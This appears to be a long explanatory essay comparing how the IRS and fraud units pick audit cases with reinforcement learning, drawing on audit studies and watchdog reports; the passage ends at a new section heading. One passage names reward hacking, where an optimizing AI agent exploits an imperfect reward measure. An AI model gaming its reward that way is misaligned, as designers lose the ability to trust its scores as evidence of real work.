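# Optimizing for what is easy to find: tax audits, fraud detection and reinforcement learning

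## What it means for a system to choose easy cases

Case selection means deciding which tax returns, benefit claims, payments or workplaces to examine when there are too many to examine them all. Tax agencies, welfare offices, insurers and safety inspectorates all have to do this, and many now rank cases with a statistical model. A common complaint is that these systems select cases where success is nearly certain, cheap or simple to record, and pass over others that matter more. Researchers who train artificial intelligence (AI) programs by trial and error have found what looks like a similar problem, in which a program earns a high score without doing the task its designers intended.

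Much of the detailed evidence about government agencies concerns the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, which has given outside researchers access to its audit records.

### The pipeline

Selection systems mostly follow the same steps. A model or a set of rules scores each case in a population. Staff examine the highest-scoring cases until they run out of hours or money, and record each result. Managers combine the results into a measure of success, which then helps determine which rules stay, how staff divide their time, and what the next model learns from.

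Black, Elzayn and colleagues built a simple version of this from IRS data in *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022). Their models predict how likely each return is to understate the tax due, or by how much. They then select the 0.644 percent of returns with the highest predictions, which matches the average share of individual returns that the IRS audited from 2010 to 2014. The audit rate fell from about 0.9 percent of individual returns for tax year 2010 to 0.25 percent for 2019, according to the US Government Accountability Office's *Tax Compliance* (2022). The number of IRS examination and collection employees has since dropped from 27,217 in fiscal year 2024 to 17,517 in January 2026, according to CFO Brew's *IRS audit revenue fell 35 percent in FY 2025*.

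In practice, choosing audits is more complicated than working down a sorted list. GAO's *Tax Enforcement* (2024) describes how the IRS selects audits in the division that handles refundable credits, which the government pays out even when they exceed the tax a person owes. Most of these audits concern the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which goes to low-income workers. A planning model first sets how many audits of each type the division will do each month. Staff can set the model to favor dollars gained, a low share of audits that change nothing, a short time per audit, or a high rate of reply from taxpayers. Available staff hours and the supply of suspicious returns limit the plan. A second program then applies rules to individual returns, using outside records such as child custody orders, and gives a risk score to the returns that break a rule. The planners assume that future audits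 of a given type will turn out like earlier ones, so past results affect how many audits of each type they plan next.

The no-change rate is the share of tax audits that end with little or no adjustment. Conversely, the hit rate of any kind of inspection is the share of examined cases in which the examiner records a violation. Both are proxy measures, meaning recorded quantities used to score a system in place of the outcome its designers want. The IRS judges its program for scoring refundable-credit returns mainly by the no-change rate.

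A fraud unit follows the same sequence, with claims or payments instead of returns. The IRS has its own fraud unit, which screens refund claims. The unit uses a computer program to look for overreported income and discrepancies in the tax withheld from pay, and it passes suspicious returns to the auditors.

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent takes an action and receives a number called a reward, and an algorithm then adjusts the agent to make actions followed by high reward more likely. Designers write the rule that computes the reward, so the reward is a proxy measure too.

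| Step | Tax agency | Fraud unit | Reinforcement learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | Returns filed | Claims or payments | Actions open to the agent |
| Score | Predicted misreporting | Predicted fraud | Predicted reward |
| Budget | Auditor hours | Investigator hours | Number of tries in training |
| Examination | Audit | Investigation | Taking the action |
| Recorded result | Change in tax | Finding, repayment or referral | Reward |
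| Measure of success | No-change rate, dollars | Confirmed cases, savings | Total reward |

*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) models the IRS's choice of audits as a bandit, a simple reinforcement learning problem in which an agent repeatedly picks options and sees the rewards only of those it picked. Each tax return is an option with 500 recorded features. The reward is the dollar adjustment after the audit, and the model retrains on the new results before choosing the next year's audits. The comparison between audits and reinforcement learning is less exact for more capable agents, which can find behavior that no designer listed, so the "population" of options has no fixed boundary.

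What anyone can learn from an audit depends on how the return was chosen. Random audits measure noncompliance in the whole population; the IRS does roughly 15,000 a year and checks each return almost line by line. Operational audits target returns that look risky or meet a rule, and usually cover only the suspicious items. Henderson and colleagues note that the agency's older general risk formula is trained only on random audits. The feedback from past selections to later ones is therefore weaker than in a bandit, and weaker than for the refundable-credit planners, who work from their own past operational results.

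A correspondence audit, conducted by mail on a few issues, costs much less than one in person. The IRS closed 497,621 audits in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Internal Revenue Service Data Book, 2025*. Mail audits made up 81 percent of them and led to $7.7 billion in recommended additional tax. The other 19 percent, conducted in person, led to $19.1 billion. The average was about $19,000 per mail audit and $200,000 per in-person audit, though the totals cover companies as well as people.

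### The expected gain from one examination

For a single case *i*, the expected recorded gain from an examination is

*p·d·v − c*

Here *p* is the chance that the case contains a violation, *d* is the chance that the examination finds the violation if there is one, *v* is the value of finding a violation, and *c* is the cost of the examination.

No audit statistic shows *d* directly. A hit rate measures *p·d*, the chance of a violation multiplied by the chance of detecting it. If inspectors record violations in 40 percent of a group of cases, perhaps 40 percent broke the rules and inspectors caught them all, or perhaps 80 percent did and inspectors caught half. Even in its random audits, the IRS makes statistical adjustments for misreporting that auditors have trouble finding. Black and colleagues cite earlier research that found those random audits understate evasion at high incomes.

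How an agency should use the formula to rank cases depends on which resource is limited. An agency that can open a fixed number of cases should take the ones with the largest *p·d·v − c*. An agency with a fixed number of hours does better to rank by *p·d·v* per hour, because one large case can use up the time for many small ones. Black and colleagues model the IRS budget both as a fixed number of audits and as a fixed sum of money. With a fixed sum, the best method is to start with the audits that return the most per dollar spent. By their estimates, audits in the highest tenth of incomes can cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest ones, so the type of budget greatly affects who is audited.

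### Three meanings of "easy"

"Easy" can refer to certainty, to cost or to record-keeping, and each touches a different part of the formula.

A case may be almost certain to be a hit, with *p·d* close to one. This certainty is the selector's estimate for a single case, and it can be low even in a group with a high rate of violations. In the random audits that Black and colleagues studied, the rate of misreporting rises with income. Yet when they trained models to predict only whether a return was wrong, the model with the lowest no-change rate picked nobody from the top fifth of earners. Misreporting was more common among these earners but harder to predict for any one person, so none of them ranked among the surest cases.

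A case may take little work to check, so that *c* is small. Sending a letter to ask for a child's school records takes little work whether or not the claim is valid. According to GAO, EITC audits took an average of 1.6 hours in fiscal year 2021, compared with 6.5 hours for all individual audits.

A case may also be easy to record as a success. A restaurant inspector can note a missing certificate in a minute, while proving that the cold store fails at night takes several visits. In the extreme, a case is recorded as a hit although nobody established a violation, as when the IRS closes a mail audit with a tax change because the taxpayer never replied (a default finding). The formula still holds when cases are easy because of low cost or high certainty, but it fails for hits without an established violation because the recorded gain no longer tracks the real one.

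The three meanings are easy to confuse because they often apply to the same case. A letter that the taxpayer never answers is cheap to send, is sure to count as a hit, and requires no argument about the evidence. But a case can be easy in one sense and hard in another. A very large company's return may be nearly certain to contain some error and still take a team months to work through, while a letter to a randomly chosen wage earner costs very little but often uncovers no error.

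### A hundred inspector hours

Suppose an office has 100 inspector hours and two types of case. A type A case takes 1 hour, succeeds 90 percent of the time, and yields $500 when it succeeds. A type B case takes 20 hours, succeeds 40 percent of the time, and yields $20,000. The office can examine 100 cases of type A or 5 of type B.

Suppose also that each dollar found in B brings another dollar of later compliance, because the person examined, or others who hear about the examination, report more honestly afterwards, while A brings no later compliance. B is then worth $80,000.

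| | Type A | Type B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected hits | 90 | 2 | A |
| Hit rate | 90% | 40% | A |
| Money per case | $450 | $8,000 | B |
| Money per hour | $450 | $400 | A |
| Recorded total | $45,000 | $40,000 | A |
| Total effect | $45,000 | $80,000 | B |

An office will choose A by a wide margin if it reports its hit rate, and B by an even wider margin if it reports money per case. When hours are scarce, the right measure of recorded money is money per hour, which slightly favors A. B would overtake A if its success rate were 46 percent instead of 40. Later compliance could change the answer even more easily, since 12.5 cents of it for each dollar found in B would be enough to make the two equal.

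Results from type A are also more predictable. The 100 cases of type A will produce close to 90 hits in any year. The 5 cases of type B have about a one in three chance of producing at most one hit, if they succeed or fail independently. A manager who has to defend the figures every year therefore has a reason to prefer A that the averages don't show.

In fiscal year 2021, according to GAO, an EITC audit led on average to $4,955 in recommended additional tax, or about $3,130 per auditor hour. An audit of someone with an income between $500,000 and $1 million led to about $29,300, or roughly $1,060 per hour. Like type B, these audits of richer taxpayers yielded more per case but much less per hour. But audits of people with incomes of $10 million or more yielded more than EITC audits on both measures, at about $344,200 per audit and $5,320 per hour. All of these are amounts that auditors recommended,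 and the IRS had collected only about 47 percent of what it recommended in individual audits closed from 2011 to 2020.

In real data, too, a higher hit rate can come with less revenue. When Black and colleagues used a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) to rank returns by the probability of a misreport, the no-change rate was 3.5 percent and the revenue was $3.05 billion. When they used the same type of model to rank the same population by the expected amount, with the same number of audits, the no-change rate rose to 23.3 percent and the revenue to $10.22 billion.

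The example depends heavily on its assumption about later compliance, which is its weakest part. In *A Welfare Analysis of Tax Audits Across the Income Distribution*, Boning, Hendren and colleagues (2025) estimate that an extra dollar spent on audits brings in more than $12 above the 90th income percentile and $5 below the median. Much of that comes from later compliance. Using random audits, they find that later compliance brings in at least three times as much revenue as the audit itself, but that the effect is fairly even across incomes. If later compliance adds three times the audit revenue for both types, A is worth $180,000 and B $160,000, so A still ranks above B, as it did on the record. B has the larger total effect only if it deters more than A per dollar recovered.

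The measures sometimes lead to similar audit plans. Officials in the refundable-credit division told GAO that a plan built only to protect revenue looks much like one built only to save time. A likely reason is that the division does all its audits by mail, so its pool contains many type A cases and few or no type B cases. With so little variety in the pool, either measure would select similar cases.

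### Four views of why it happens

Suppose an office spends its 100 hours on A year after year. One view is that quick, certain cases are the best use of a small budget. *Effects of Recent Reductions in the Internal Revenue Service's Appropriations* gives the rule that, other considerations aside, the IRS should audit the cases with the highest known return on investment. Another view is that the designers gave the system the wrong target, such as the hit rate, and that it selects well for that target. Others blame the data, because a system cannot learn about cases it never examines, a problem called selective labels. The last view is that strong optimization exploits any imperfect measure, which machine learning researchers call reward exploitation or reward hacking, so a better target would only move the problem elsewhere.

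These views can all be partly right about the same office, but they disagree on questions that evidence can address. The defense of choosing easy cases holds only if $45,000 exceeds what B would have brought in, even after counting later effects. It also implies that with more hours the office would work through its good A cases and move on to B. If the target was the problem, the choices should change when managers score the office on total effect.

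The 40 percent hit rate for B cases is also an estimate, and it may be unreliable. An office that opens five B cases a year can observe a rate of 40 or 60 percent but nothing in between, while the ranking depends on whether the true rate is above or below 45 percent. If the office opens no B cases, its estimate may be little more than a guess, and changing the target would not improve it. If the office did adopt total effect as its measure, a more powerful selector might find more real compliance, or it might find cases where the estimate of later compliance is too high.

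## The view that cheap and certain cases are the best use of a small budget

The IRS has defended choosing easy cases. In April 2019 Senator Ron Wyden asked the commissioner, Charles Rettig, why the agency audited EITC recipients at higher rates than people with high incomes, and asked for a plan to correct the imbalance. According to ProPublica's *IRS admits to auditing poor Americans more often than the rich*, the IRS had done about 380,000 EITC audits the year before, 39 percent of all its audits. Fairly low-grade employees did them by mail and spent little time on each. In his report that September, Rettig called these audits "the most efficient use of available IRS examination resources." Audits of the rich took senior examiners many hours, and those examiners were leaving the agency faster than others. Rettig agreed that auditing more wealthy people would be a good idea, but said nothing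 would change until Congress restored the money it had cut.

### The case as its holders make it

Kim Bloomquist, a former senior economist in the IRS's research office, compared the returns from auditing EITC claimants and the rich in a column for Bloomberg Law. Rettig had said that EITC audits took 5 hours on average, and audits of people with incomes of $10 million or more took 61 to 251 hours. Assuming about 250 hours for audits of the rich, Bloomquist found that both kinds led to roughly $1,000 of recommended tax per hour. At that rate, EITC audits probably cost less per dollar of recommended tax, because the examiners who do them are on a much lower pay grade. But the result depends heavily on the 250-hour assumption. At 61 hours, audits of the rich would lead to about $4,000 of recommended tax per hour.

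Rettig also argued that the IRS could not simply move its junior examiners onto complex returns, because they lack the experience and skills. If so, the earlier example is too simple in treating all 100 of the office's hours as interchangeable, because a real agency can use some of its hours only on type A cases.

The EITC also has a high rate of improper payments, which may be why its claimants face more audits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Audits of EITC Returns* (2022). About 2 in 10 individual taxpayers claim the credit, but they account for about 4 in 10 individual audits. Three-quarters of EITC audits in fiscal year 2018 took place before the IRS paid the refund, so the agency could withhold disputed money rather than collect it later.

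According to the newsletter Tax News & Views, Rettig reminded members of Congress that a payment-integrity law requires the IRS to audit a percentage of EITC returns to measure how often it pays the credit in error. That requirement can explain only a small part of the EITC audits. If roughly 15,000 random audits a year can measure noncompliance among all individual taxpayers, measuring errors in one credit should not take hundreds of thousands.

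Certainty has a defense of its own, which is that a fruitless audit costs an honest person time and worry. In Bloomquist's figures for tax year 2015, 9.1 percent of EITC audits ended with no change, compared with 23.4 percent of audits of people with incomes of $10 million or more. The IRS seems to lean further toward certainty when it is short of staff. Officials told GAO, in a passage that The Washington Times (2022) quotes, that as the agency does fewer audits it tends to select the returns with the highest chance of a change. (Default findings account for part of the low no-change rate for EITC audits.)

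Wyden (2019), in *Wyden Pushes IRS to Increase High-Income Taxpayer Audits*, called the reply "deeply cynical" and asked the IRS to use its existing money to raise audit rates for high incomes at least to the EITC rate. The senator argued, among other things, that businesses and high-income people probably owe most of the unpaid tax. GAO does put EITC misreporting at only 6 percent of the 2011 to 2013 tax gap, the difference between the taxes people owe and what they pay voluntarily and on time. But this does not refute the defense, because an agency with few audit hours needs to know how much the next hour will recover, and a very large pool of unpaid tax can be very slow to recover.

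### The rule of equal marginal returns

Economists would state the defense as a rule that an agency should divide its budget so that the last hour spent on each type of case recovers the same amount. If one more hour would recover $3,000 on EITC claims and $5,000 on partnerships, moving an hour from claims to partnerships gains $2,000, and the agency should keep moving hours until the two amounts are equal.

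For two types of case, let *R_A(h)* be the money an office recovers from *h* hours on type A when it takes the best cases first, and *R_B(h)* the same for type B. The best split of *H* hours satisfies

*R′_A(h_A) = R′_B(h_B)*, with *h_A + h_B = H*

where *R′* is the extra money from one more hour. If A's extra money stays above B's even when all the hours go to A, the office should do only A.

In the earlier example, type A yielded $450 per hour and type B $400, so an office that counted only recorded money would do only A cases. That assumed every A case yielded as much as the first. If instead the best A case yields $450 and each later one yields $1.25 less, the forty-first yields $400. The office should then do 40 A cases and spend its other 60 hours on three B cases, for an expected total of about $41,000. Doing only A would bring in about $38,800. An official who compared A's average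 yield with B's would do too many A cases, because after 60 of them the average is still about $413 per hour, although the sixtieth yielded only $376.

Bloomquist's and GAO's figures are averages of this sort. The Congressional Research Service's *The Distribution of IRS Enforcement Activity Funded by the Inflation Reduction Act* also notes that GAO's revenue per hour ignores the cost of collecting the tax and any effect of audits on voluntary compliance. Testing the rule requires data on what different selections would have found or on what happened when the number of audits changed.

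### Sure hits bring in less money

Black and colleagues used about 71,900 random audits of returns for 2010 to 2014, which included people the IRS would rarely choose to audit. They set aside a quarter of the audits for testing, trained their models on the rest, and used sampling weights to scale the results up to all taxpayers. They counted a return as wrong if it understated the tax by more than $200. Each model ranked the returns in the test set, and the researchers treated the highest-ranked returns as audited, up to the equivalent of about 1.1 million audits a year.

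The baseline was linear discriminant analysis, which scores each return with a weighted sum of its features and roughly matches the IRS's historical approach. When used to predict whether a return was wrong, it had a no-change rate of 12.8 percent and found $6.07 billion. The random forest that predicted errors had a no-change rate of 3.5 percent but found only half as much money as the baseline. The random forest that predicted amounts found the most money of the three.

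An oracle, a hypothetical selector that knows every true outcome, would have found $29.40 billion with the same number of audits. The forest that predicted errors chose almost none of the returns the oracle would have chosen, while the forest that predicted amounts chose 23 percent of them.

So the surest cases are a poor guide to where the money is. The result is weaker evidence about cheap cases, because fixing the number of audits counts a letter and a months-long investigation as equal uses of the budget. The audits chosen by the error-predicting forest would take $0.08 billion of examiner time and find about $38 per dollar spent. Those chosen by the amount-predicting forest would find more in total, but they would take $0.50 billion and find only about $20 per dollar.

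### When money is the limit

Black and colleagues then replaced the fixed number of audits with a budget of $125 million, their estimate of what the IRS spent on examiners' time for audits in an average year. They estimated the cost of an audit by multiplying the hours that past operational audits took by the examiner's hourly pay, then averaging the result over people with similar incomes and types of return. With a fixed budget, the best plan is to start with the audits that bring in the most money per dollar spent.

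Each cell below gives the revenue found, followed by the no-change rate.

| Model and prediction | Fixed number of audits | $125 million, ranking ignores cost | $125 million, ranking by return per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear method, chance of error | $6.07bn, 12.8% | $2.3bn, 22% | $18.8bn, 33% |
| Random forest, chance of error | $3.05bn, 3.5% | $3.7bn, 4% | $19.0bn, 29% |
| Random forest, amount | $10.22bn, 23.3% | $2.2bn, 30% | $21.1bn, 35% |

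Under the dollar budget, the model that predicts amounts falls from first place to last if the ranking ignores cost, because a few expensive audits use up the money. Ranking by return per dollar fixes this, but it shifts audits almost entirely to lower-income taxpayers, whichever model is used. The result looks much like the IRS's actual selection in 2014.

This is good evidence for the defense's claim about cheap cases, but not for its claim about certain ones. With the same money and the same random forest, ranking cases by the chance of an error found $3.7 billion, while ranking them by that chance per dollar of cost found $19.0 billion. The more productive plan also has a no-change rate of 29 to 35 percent, so an agency that followed it would audit many honest people with low incomes and could hardly claim to be sparing the compliant.

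The size of these returns is also odd. Finding $21.1 billion by spending $125 million is a return of about $169 per dollar. The average EITC audit yielded roughly $5,000 in 2021. At that rate, finding $21.1 billion would take more than 4 million audits, over five times the number of operational audits in the researchers' data for 2014, with less than $30 of examiner time for each.

Part of the explanation is probably that the simulation takes its costs from operational audits, many of which are done by letter, and its amounts from random audits, which are much more thorough. It therefore seems to treat a cheap letter as if it found everything a thorough examination would have found.

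Black and colleagues argue that the costs result partly from the IRS's own choices. The agency has chosen to audit poorer people by mail and richer people in person, and to treat a failure to reply as an admission of error. They also concede that a shortage of auditors with the right expertise may limit the IRS more than a shortage of money.

### Returns when an auditor visits

Boning and colleagues used the IRS's internal cost data and logs of auditors' activities to compare the cost of auditing returns for 2010 to 2014 with the revenue those audits brought in. The average in-person audit cost $6,418 and collected $13,930. Auditors' wages for hours spent on enforcement made up only 19 percent of the cost. The rest went to expenses such as management, support staff, benefits, rent and computers.

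| Income group | Average direct return per dollar | Direct return on the next dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Bottom half | $0.96 | About $1 |
| 90th to 99th percentile | $2.18 | $2.99 |
| 99th to 99.9th percentile | $3.20 | $4.35 |
| Top 0.1 percent | $6.29 | $8.63 |

Boning and colleagues used the 40 percent fall in audit rates over those years to estimate the return on an additional dollar of spending rather than the average return. If the IRS had dropped its least productive audits first, average revenue from the remaining audits should have risen, but it hardly changed. They conclude that the agency was putting other criteria ahead of return per dollar, which is a problem for the argument that its choices are efficient. They also estimate that 27 percent of costs are fixed, so an additional audit costs less than an average one and its return is higher.

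People whom the IRS had audited at random paid more tax for up to 14 years afterwards. The extra tax was worth $3,258 per audit in present value, or 3.2 times what the audit itself recovered. Counting it multiplies each return on audit spending by about 4.2, which raises $2.99 to the total of more than $12 mentioned earlier. It does not change the order, since visits to high earners were already the better use of the next dollar. Within the top 1 percent, though, the data are too thin for a precise estimate of the effect on later compliance.

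Auditing higher-income taxpayers also burdens them less for each dollar raised. Boning and colleagues measured this burden by dividing what people would pay to avoid an audit, including its hassle, by the net revenue the audit raises. The burden per dollar is $1.13 for taxpayers between the 90th and 99th income percentiles and $1.40 for those between the 20th and 30th.

### Why the two studies disagree

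Black and colleagues would spend the next dollar of an audit budget on people with the lowest incomes, while Boning and colleagues would spend it on those with the highest. They disagree mostly because they consider different types of audit. Boning and colleagues report returns for in-person audits, which barely pay for themselves when the taxpayer has a below-median income. Those returns don't measure what an audit by letter would bring in. Black and colleagues let the method vary with income, as the IRS does, so they compare letters to the poor with visits to the rich.

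Their cost measures differ as well. If Boning and colleagues had counted only wages for enforcement hours, as Black and colleagues roughly do, their average return would be about $11 per dollar instead of $2.17, still far below $169. Much of the remaining gap is probably because Black and colleagues pick out the cheapest cases and credit them with the findings of random audits. They also count misreporting whether or not anyone ever paid, while Boning and colleagues count money that the IRS collected.

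Only the study by Boning and colleagues includes later compliance, which is hard to value for EITC audits by mail. Wyden's letter cites IRS research finding that for each dollar of EITC benefit under audit, families left 63 to 73 cents unclaimed in future years. Wyden argues that these families were otherwise eligible and feared another audit. To the extent that he is right, a measure of later revenue would count the harm to them as a benefit, because the government keeps the money they don't claim.

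Extra audits of the rich can also turn up little tax for the time they take. In 2020 the Treasury directed the IRS to audit at least 8 percent of returns with incomes of $10 million or more, and the IRS set up two initiatives to reach that target. According to GAO, audits under these initiatives led to between $62 and $816 of recommended tax per audit hour in fiscal years 2021 and 2022. Other audits in the same income group led to $5,752 per hour in 2021 and $29,055 in 2022.

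IRS officials told GAO that the auditors were still gaining experience and that simpler audits close first, so these early results probably understate later returns. But returns would have to rise greatly to match the $3,130 per hour that EITC audits brought in in 2021. For these cases at least, the group's high average return was a poor predictor of what more audits would bring in. Returns on hard cases are also erratic, as the jump from $5,752 to $29,055 in a single year shows.

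### The staff cuts of 2025

If a lack of money keeps the IRS on easy cases, its choice of cases should change when its budget does, and in the 2010s it did. GAO found that audit rates fell between tax years 2010 and 2019, and that they fell most for people with incomes of $200,000 and above. IRS officials explained that audits of lower-income taxpayers are more automated and can continue with fewer staff.

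Staff losses also made complex audits take longer. Between fiscal years 2010 and 2021, the average hours per audit more than doubled for taxpayers with incomes of $200,000 or more, partly because departing auditors left cases for others to pick up. An efficiency comparison made while the agency was shrinking therefore overstates what a complex audit would cost with a stable staff.

The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 temporarily gave the IRS extra funds, and its examination and collection staff grew from 20,098 at the end of fiscal year 2023 to 27,217 a year later. Over the same period, audits started on individuals with incomes above $400,000 rose from roughly 35,000 a year to 58,000, while audits of everyone else declined, according to Taxgirl's *IRS Enforcement Revenue Fell To $93.8 Billion In 2025* (2026). Rettig had said funding would make this shift possible. But the IRS had also adopted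 an explicit strategy of concentrating on high incomes, so funding was not the only thing that changed.

The IRS staff shrank again in fiscal year 2025, by 27 or 28 percent. Journal of Accountancy's *IRS enforcement activity fell despite record tax collections, TIGTA says* reports that revenue from audits fell by 35 percent and that the IRS started 30 percent fewer individual audits. The figures come from the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), the agency's watchdog. Audits started on people with incomes above $400,000 fell by 27 percent. By these figures, the cuts did not shift audits toward poorer taxpayers as the cuts of the 2010s had.

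Taxgirl's counts from the same TIGTA report don't quite match. In those counts, audits of people with incomes at or below $400,000 fell from 329,000 to 264,000, and audits of people above that level fell from 58,000 to 43,000. Total audits fell 21 percent, with a somewhat steeper drop for the higher-income group. By either set of figures, people with incomes above $400,000 received between 14 and 16 percent of new individual audits in both years.

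Fiscal year 2025 is a weak test of this view, because for much of it officials weren't choosing which cases to keep. The division for small businesses and the self-employed paused new audits from March 2025 until the end of the fiscal year because its officials did not know what resources they would have. The IRS also lost similar shares of the staff who do hard and easy work. A *Snapshot Report* on the IRS workforce found that by January 2026 about 33 percent of revenue agents, who do the harder work, and 32 percent of tax examiners, who do the easier work, had left.

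The 35 percent fall in revenue also doesn't measure what the missing auditors would have found, because audits often take years to close and much of the loss from audits that never started is still to come.

Total enforcement revenue fell by only about 5 percent in 2025, because most of it comes from the easier work of collecting debts that the IRS already knows about. Collection brought in 84 percent of enforcement revenue in fiscal years 2023 to 2025. Yet tax that is reported but not paid makes up only about 14 percent of the tax gap, while underreporting makes up about 77 percent.

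Treasury officials told Reuters that enforcement revenue rose by 12 percent in the first five months of fiscal year 2026 (*Tax enforcement weakened after Trump job cuts, IRS data shows*). An agency can increase this revenue by sending reminder notices, even while it finds less and less of the tax that people hide.

### Hard cases that come to nothing

Partnership audits fell furthest, by 76 percent, from 6,709 started in fiscal year 2023 to 2,285 in 2024 and 1,589 in 2025. More than four-fifths of the drop came in fiscal year 2024, when the IRS was still hiring, although Michigan Public's *The IRS slashed its staff. One result?* links it to the departure of thousands of auditors. TIGTA attributes the decline to a reorganization, shifting staff and training delays, with the workforce cuts coming last. More money did not lead to more hard cases here, at least not quickly.

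A partnership pays no income tax itself and passes its profits on to its partners, who may be people, companies or other partnerships. Large ones can have many tiers and hundreds of thousands of partners. The number of partnerships with assets of $10 million or more rose from 140,577 for tax year 2011 to 334,686 for 2023, while the share that the IRS audited fell from 2.7 percent to less than 0.1 percent. TIGTA's *The IRS Has Yet to Develop a Successful Strategy for Examining Large Partnership Returns* (2026), the source of these figures, also reports that 44 percent of all partnership audits for tax year 2014 ended with no change to the return, as did 47 percent for 2021.

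The IRS tried to improve its audit selection with machine learning. Specialists identified high-risk transactions, and a model built on their advice selected 1,617 of the largest partnerships from 282,884 partnership returns for tax year 2021. Staff narrowed these down to 150 and then to 78, and added four related partnerships for a total of 82. By the end of 2025 the IRS had closed 36 of these cases, 33 of them (92 percent) with no change.

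The rate may fall, since audits that find nothing tend to close sooner. But even if all the open cases end in an adjustment, 40 percent of the 82 will have ended without one. TIGTA thinks the IRS may need to keep refining its selection models.

GAO found that more than 80 percent of audits of large partnerships for tax years 2010 to 2018 ended with no change, twice the rate for large corporations. When audits did lead to a change, the average adjustment was negative, according to Accounting Today's *IRS plans better audits of large partnerships*.

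On the other side, TIGTA cites a 2024 study, in which the IRS took part, that estimates a return of $20 per dollar spent on audits of complex partnerships. Audits with a high no-change rate can still have a high return if the successful ones bring in enough money. But at a no-change rate of 92 percent, each successful audit must bring in between six and seven times as much as at a rate of 47 percent to give the same return per audit.

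We also can't tell from a no-change result whether the partnership was honest or the auditors missed something. The IRS acknowledges that it struggles to detect sophisticated noncompliance by partnerships, so poor detection surely explains some of these results. TIGTA raised both possibilities in 2022, when it found a no-change rate of 78 percent under new partnership audit rules. The Journal of Accountancy quotes TIGTA as concluding that the rate suggested compliant taxpayers might be bearing the burden while noncompliant ones escaped notice.

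The IRS sometimes dropped cheap leads on partnerships. In October 2023 it wrote to 483 partnerships whose balance sheets contained discrepancies. It received no answer from 163 and rejected the answers of another 182. In April 2024 officials decided not to audit any of them. Reviewing the replies had used up much of the time the law allows for an audit, and staff had higher priorities, including the program with the 82 large partnerships.

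These letters were not formal audits, so the partnerships had no duty to reply and faced no consequence for ignoring them. An EITC claimant who ignores an audit letter, by contrast, loses the credit. The cost of a case therefore depends partly on the rule for what happens when nobody answers.

### The version that survives

The evidence is against choosing cases for their certainty. In simulations by Black and colleagues, choosing the cases that a random forest rated most likely to contain errors found much less money than using other rankings, under both kinds of budget. The remaining argument for choosing the surest cases is that it spares honest people. That is a reasonable aim, but an agency that adopts it should admit that it is giving up revenue.

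The argument from cost is stronger, mainly over a short period. In the middle of a budget year, an IRS commissioner has to work with the examiners already on staff, and the junior ones can audit by mail but can't audit a partnership. Rettig was right that reassigning them would not produce audits of the rich. The poor early results from the high-income initiatives and the partnership program also suggest that an agency can't quickly learn to do difficult audits well, even when it has the money and the instructions to do them.

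The argument weakens over several years, because the agency and Congress decide what kind of examiner to hire and train. The estimates by Boning and colleagues suggest that the next dollar for in-person audits should go to auditing people with high incomes. They do not show that this dollar is better spent than the next dollar on letters, and neither study compares the full costs, money actually collected and later compliance for both methods.

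Even in the short run, the defense holds only if the IRS sends its audit letters where they bring in the most money. Bloomquist compared EITC claimants with other taxpayers who had incomes up to $50,000. From 2010 to 2015 the IRS audited the claimants at four times the rate of the others, although audits that found something led to between $500 and $2,000 more in additional tax when they were of the others. The comparison leaves out the hours spent and the audits that found nothing, so it doesn't prove that the IRS was wasting effort. But if the hours were similar, the IRS could have recovered more by moving some of its junior examiners from EITC claimants to other low-income taxpayers, without new money or more audits of the rich.

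## The view that the system was given the wrong target

Even an agency that can afford only cheap audits has to decide which errors its model should predict. Some critics think this decision causes most of the trouble. They say the model predicts its target well enough, but the target differs from what the agency wants, and the cases ranked highest by one measure are ranked much lower by the other.

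A selector can do worse than an oracle because its predictions are poor or because its target is wrong. If the target is wrong, even perfect predictions would lead it to select the wrong cases. More data and better models reduce only the loss from poor predictions. To measure the loss from a wrong target, researchers have to change the target while keeping the data, the type of model and the number of audits the same.

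In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) made this comparison for people who claim the EITC. They were trying to explain why the IRS audits Black taxpayers far more often than others, even though its automated selection doesn't use race.

### Audit rates by race

The researchers had records of about 148 million individual returns for tax year 2014 and of roughly 780,000 operational audits of those returns. They also had nearly 72,000 random audits of returns for 2010 to 2014.

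The IRS does not ask taxpayers their race. Elzayn and colleagues therefore estimated the probability that each filer is Black from the filer's first name, last name and census block group, a neighborhood of 600 to 3,000 people. The method applies Bayes' rule:

*Pr(Black | names, place) ∝ Pr(first name | Black) · Pr(last name | Black) · Pr(place | Black) · Pr(Black)*

Multiplying the terms assumes that names and neighborhoods are unrelated among people of the same race, which is probably false. The researchers avoided this assumption by using the neighborhood alone, and got similar results with a wider range.

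Probabilities like these can't give an exact audit rate for each race, but they can put limits on the gap. Let *b* be a filer's estimated probability of being Black. Let *B* be 1 if the filer is in fact Black and 0 otherwise, and let *A* be 1 if the IRS audited the return. One estimate of the gap weights each return by *b* when averaging the audits of Black filers, and by 1 − *b* when averaging everyone else's. Another fits a straight line of *A* on *b* and takes the slope. In large samples they differ from the true gap *D* as follows:

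*weighted estimate = D − E[Cov(A, B | b)] / Var(B)*

*slope estimate = D + E[Cov(A, b | B)] / Var(b)*

The weighted estimate is too low if the IRS audits Black filers more often than other filers with the same *b*. The slope estimate is too high if audits become more common as *b* rises among filers of the same race. That could happen because people with distinctively Black names tend to have lower incomes. If both conditions hold, the true gap lies between the two estimates. The researchers tested both conditions by matching returns to North Carolina voter records, which include race. Both held for taxpayers as a whole and for EITC claimants. For people who don't claim the credit, the evidence for the second condition was unclear, so the slope estimate is a less certain upper limit for that group.

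The IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, depending on the estimate. The audit rates were 1.24 percent for Black taxpayers and 0.43 percent for others under the weighted estimate, and 1.71 percent and 0.36 percent under the slope estimate.

Only about a fifth of the gap arises because Black taxpayers claim the EITC more often and the IRS audits EITC claimants more often. In the researchers' preferred breakdown, 70 to 73 percent comes from differences in audit rates between Black and other claimants, although other breakdowns put this share between 32 and 83 percent. The IRS audited Black claimants at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of other claimants, nearly always by mail. Black claimants tend to underreport larger amounts, but the IRS also audited them more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts.

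### Changing only the target

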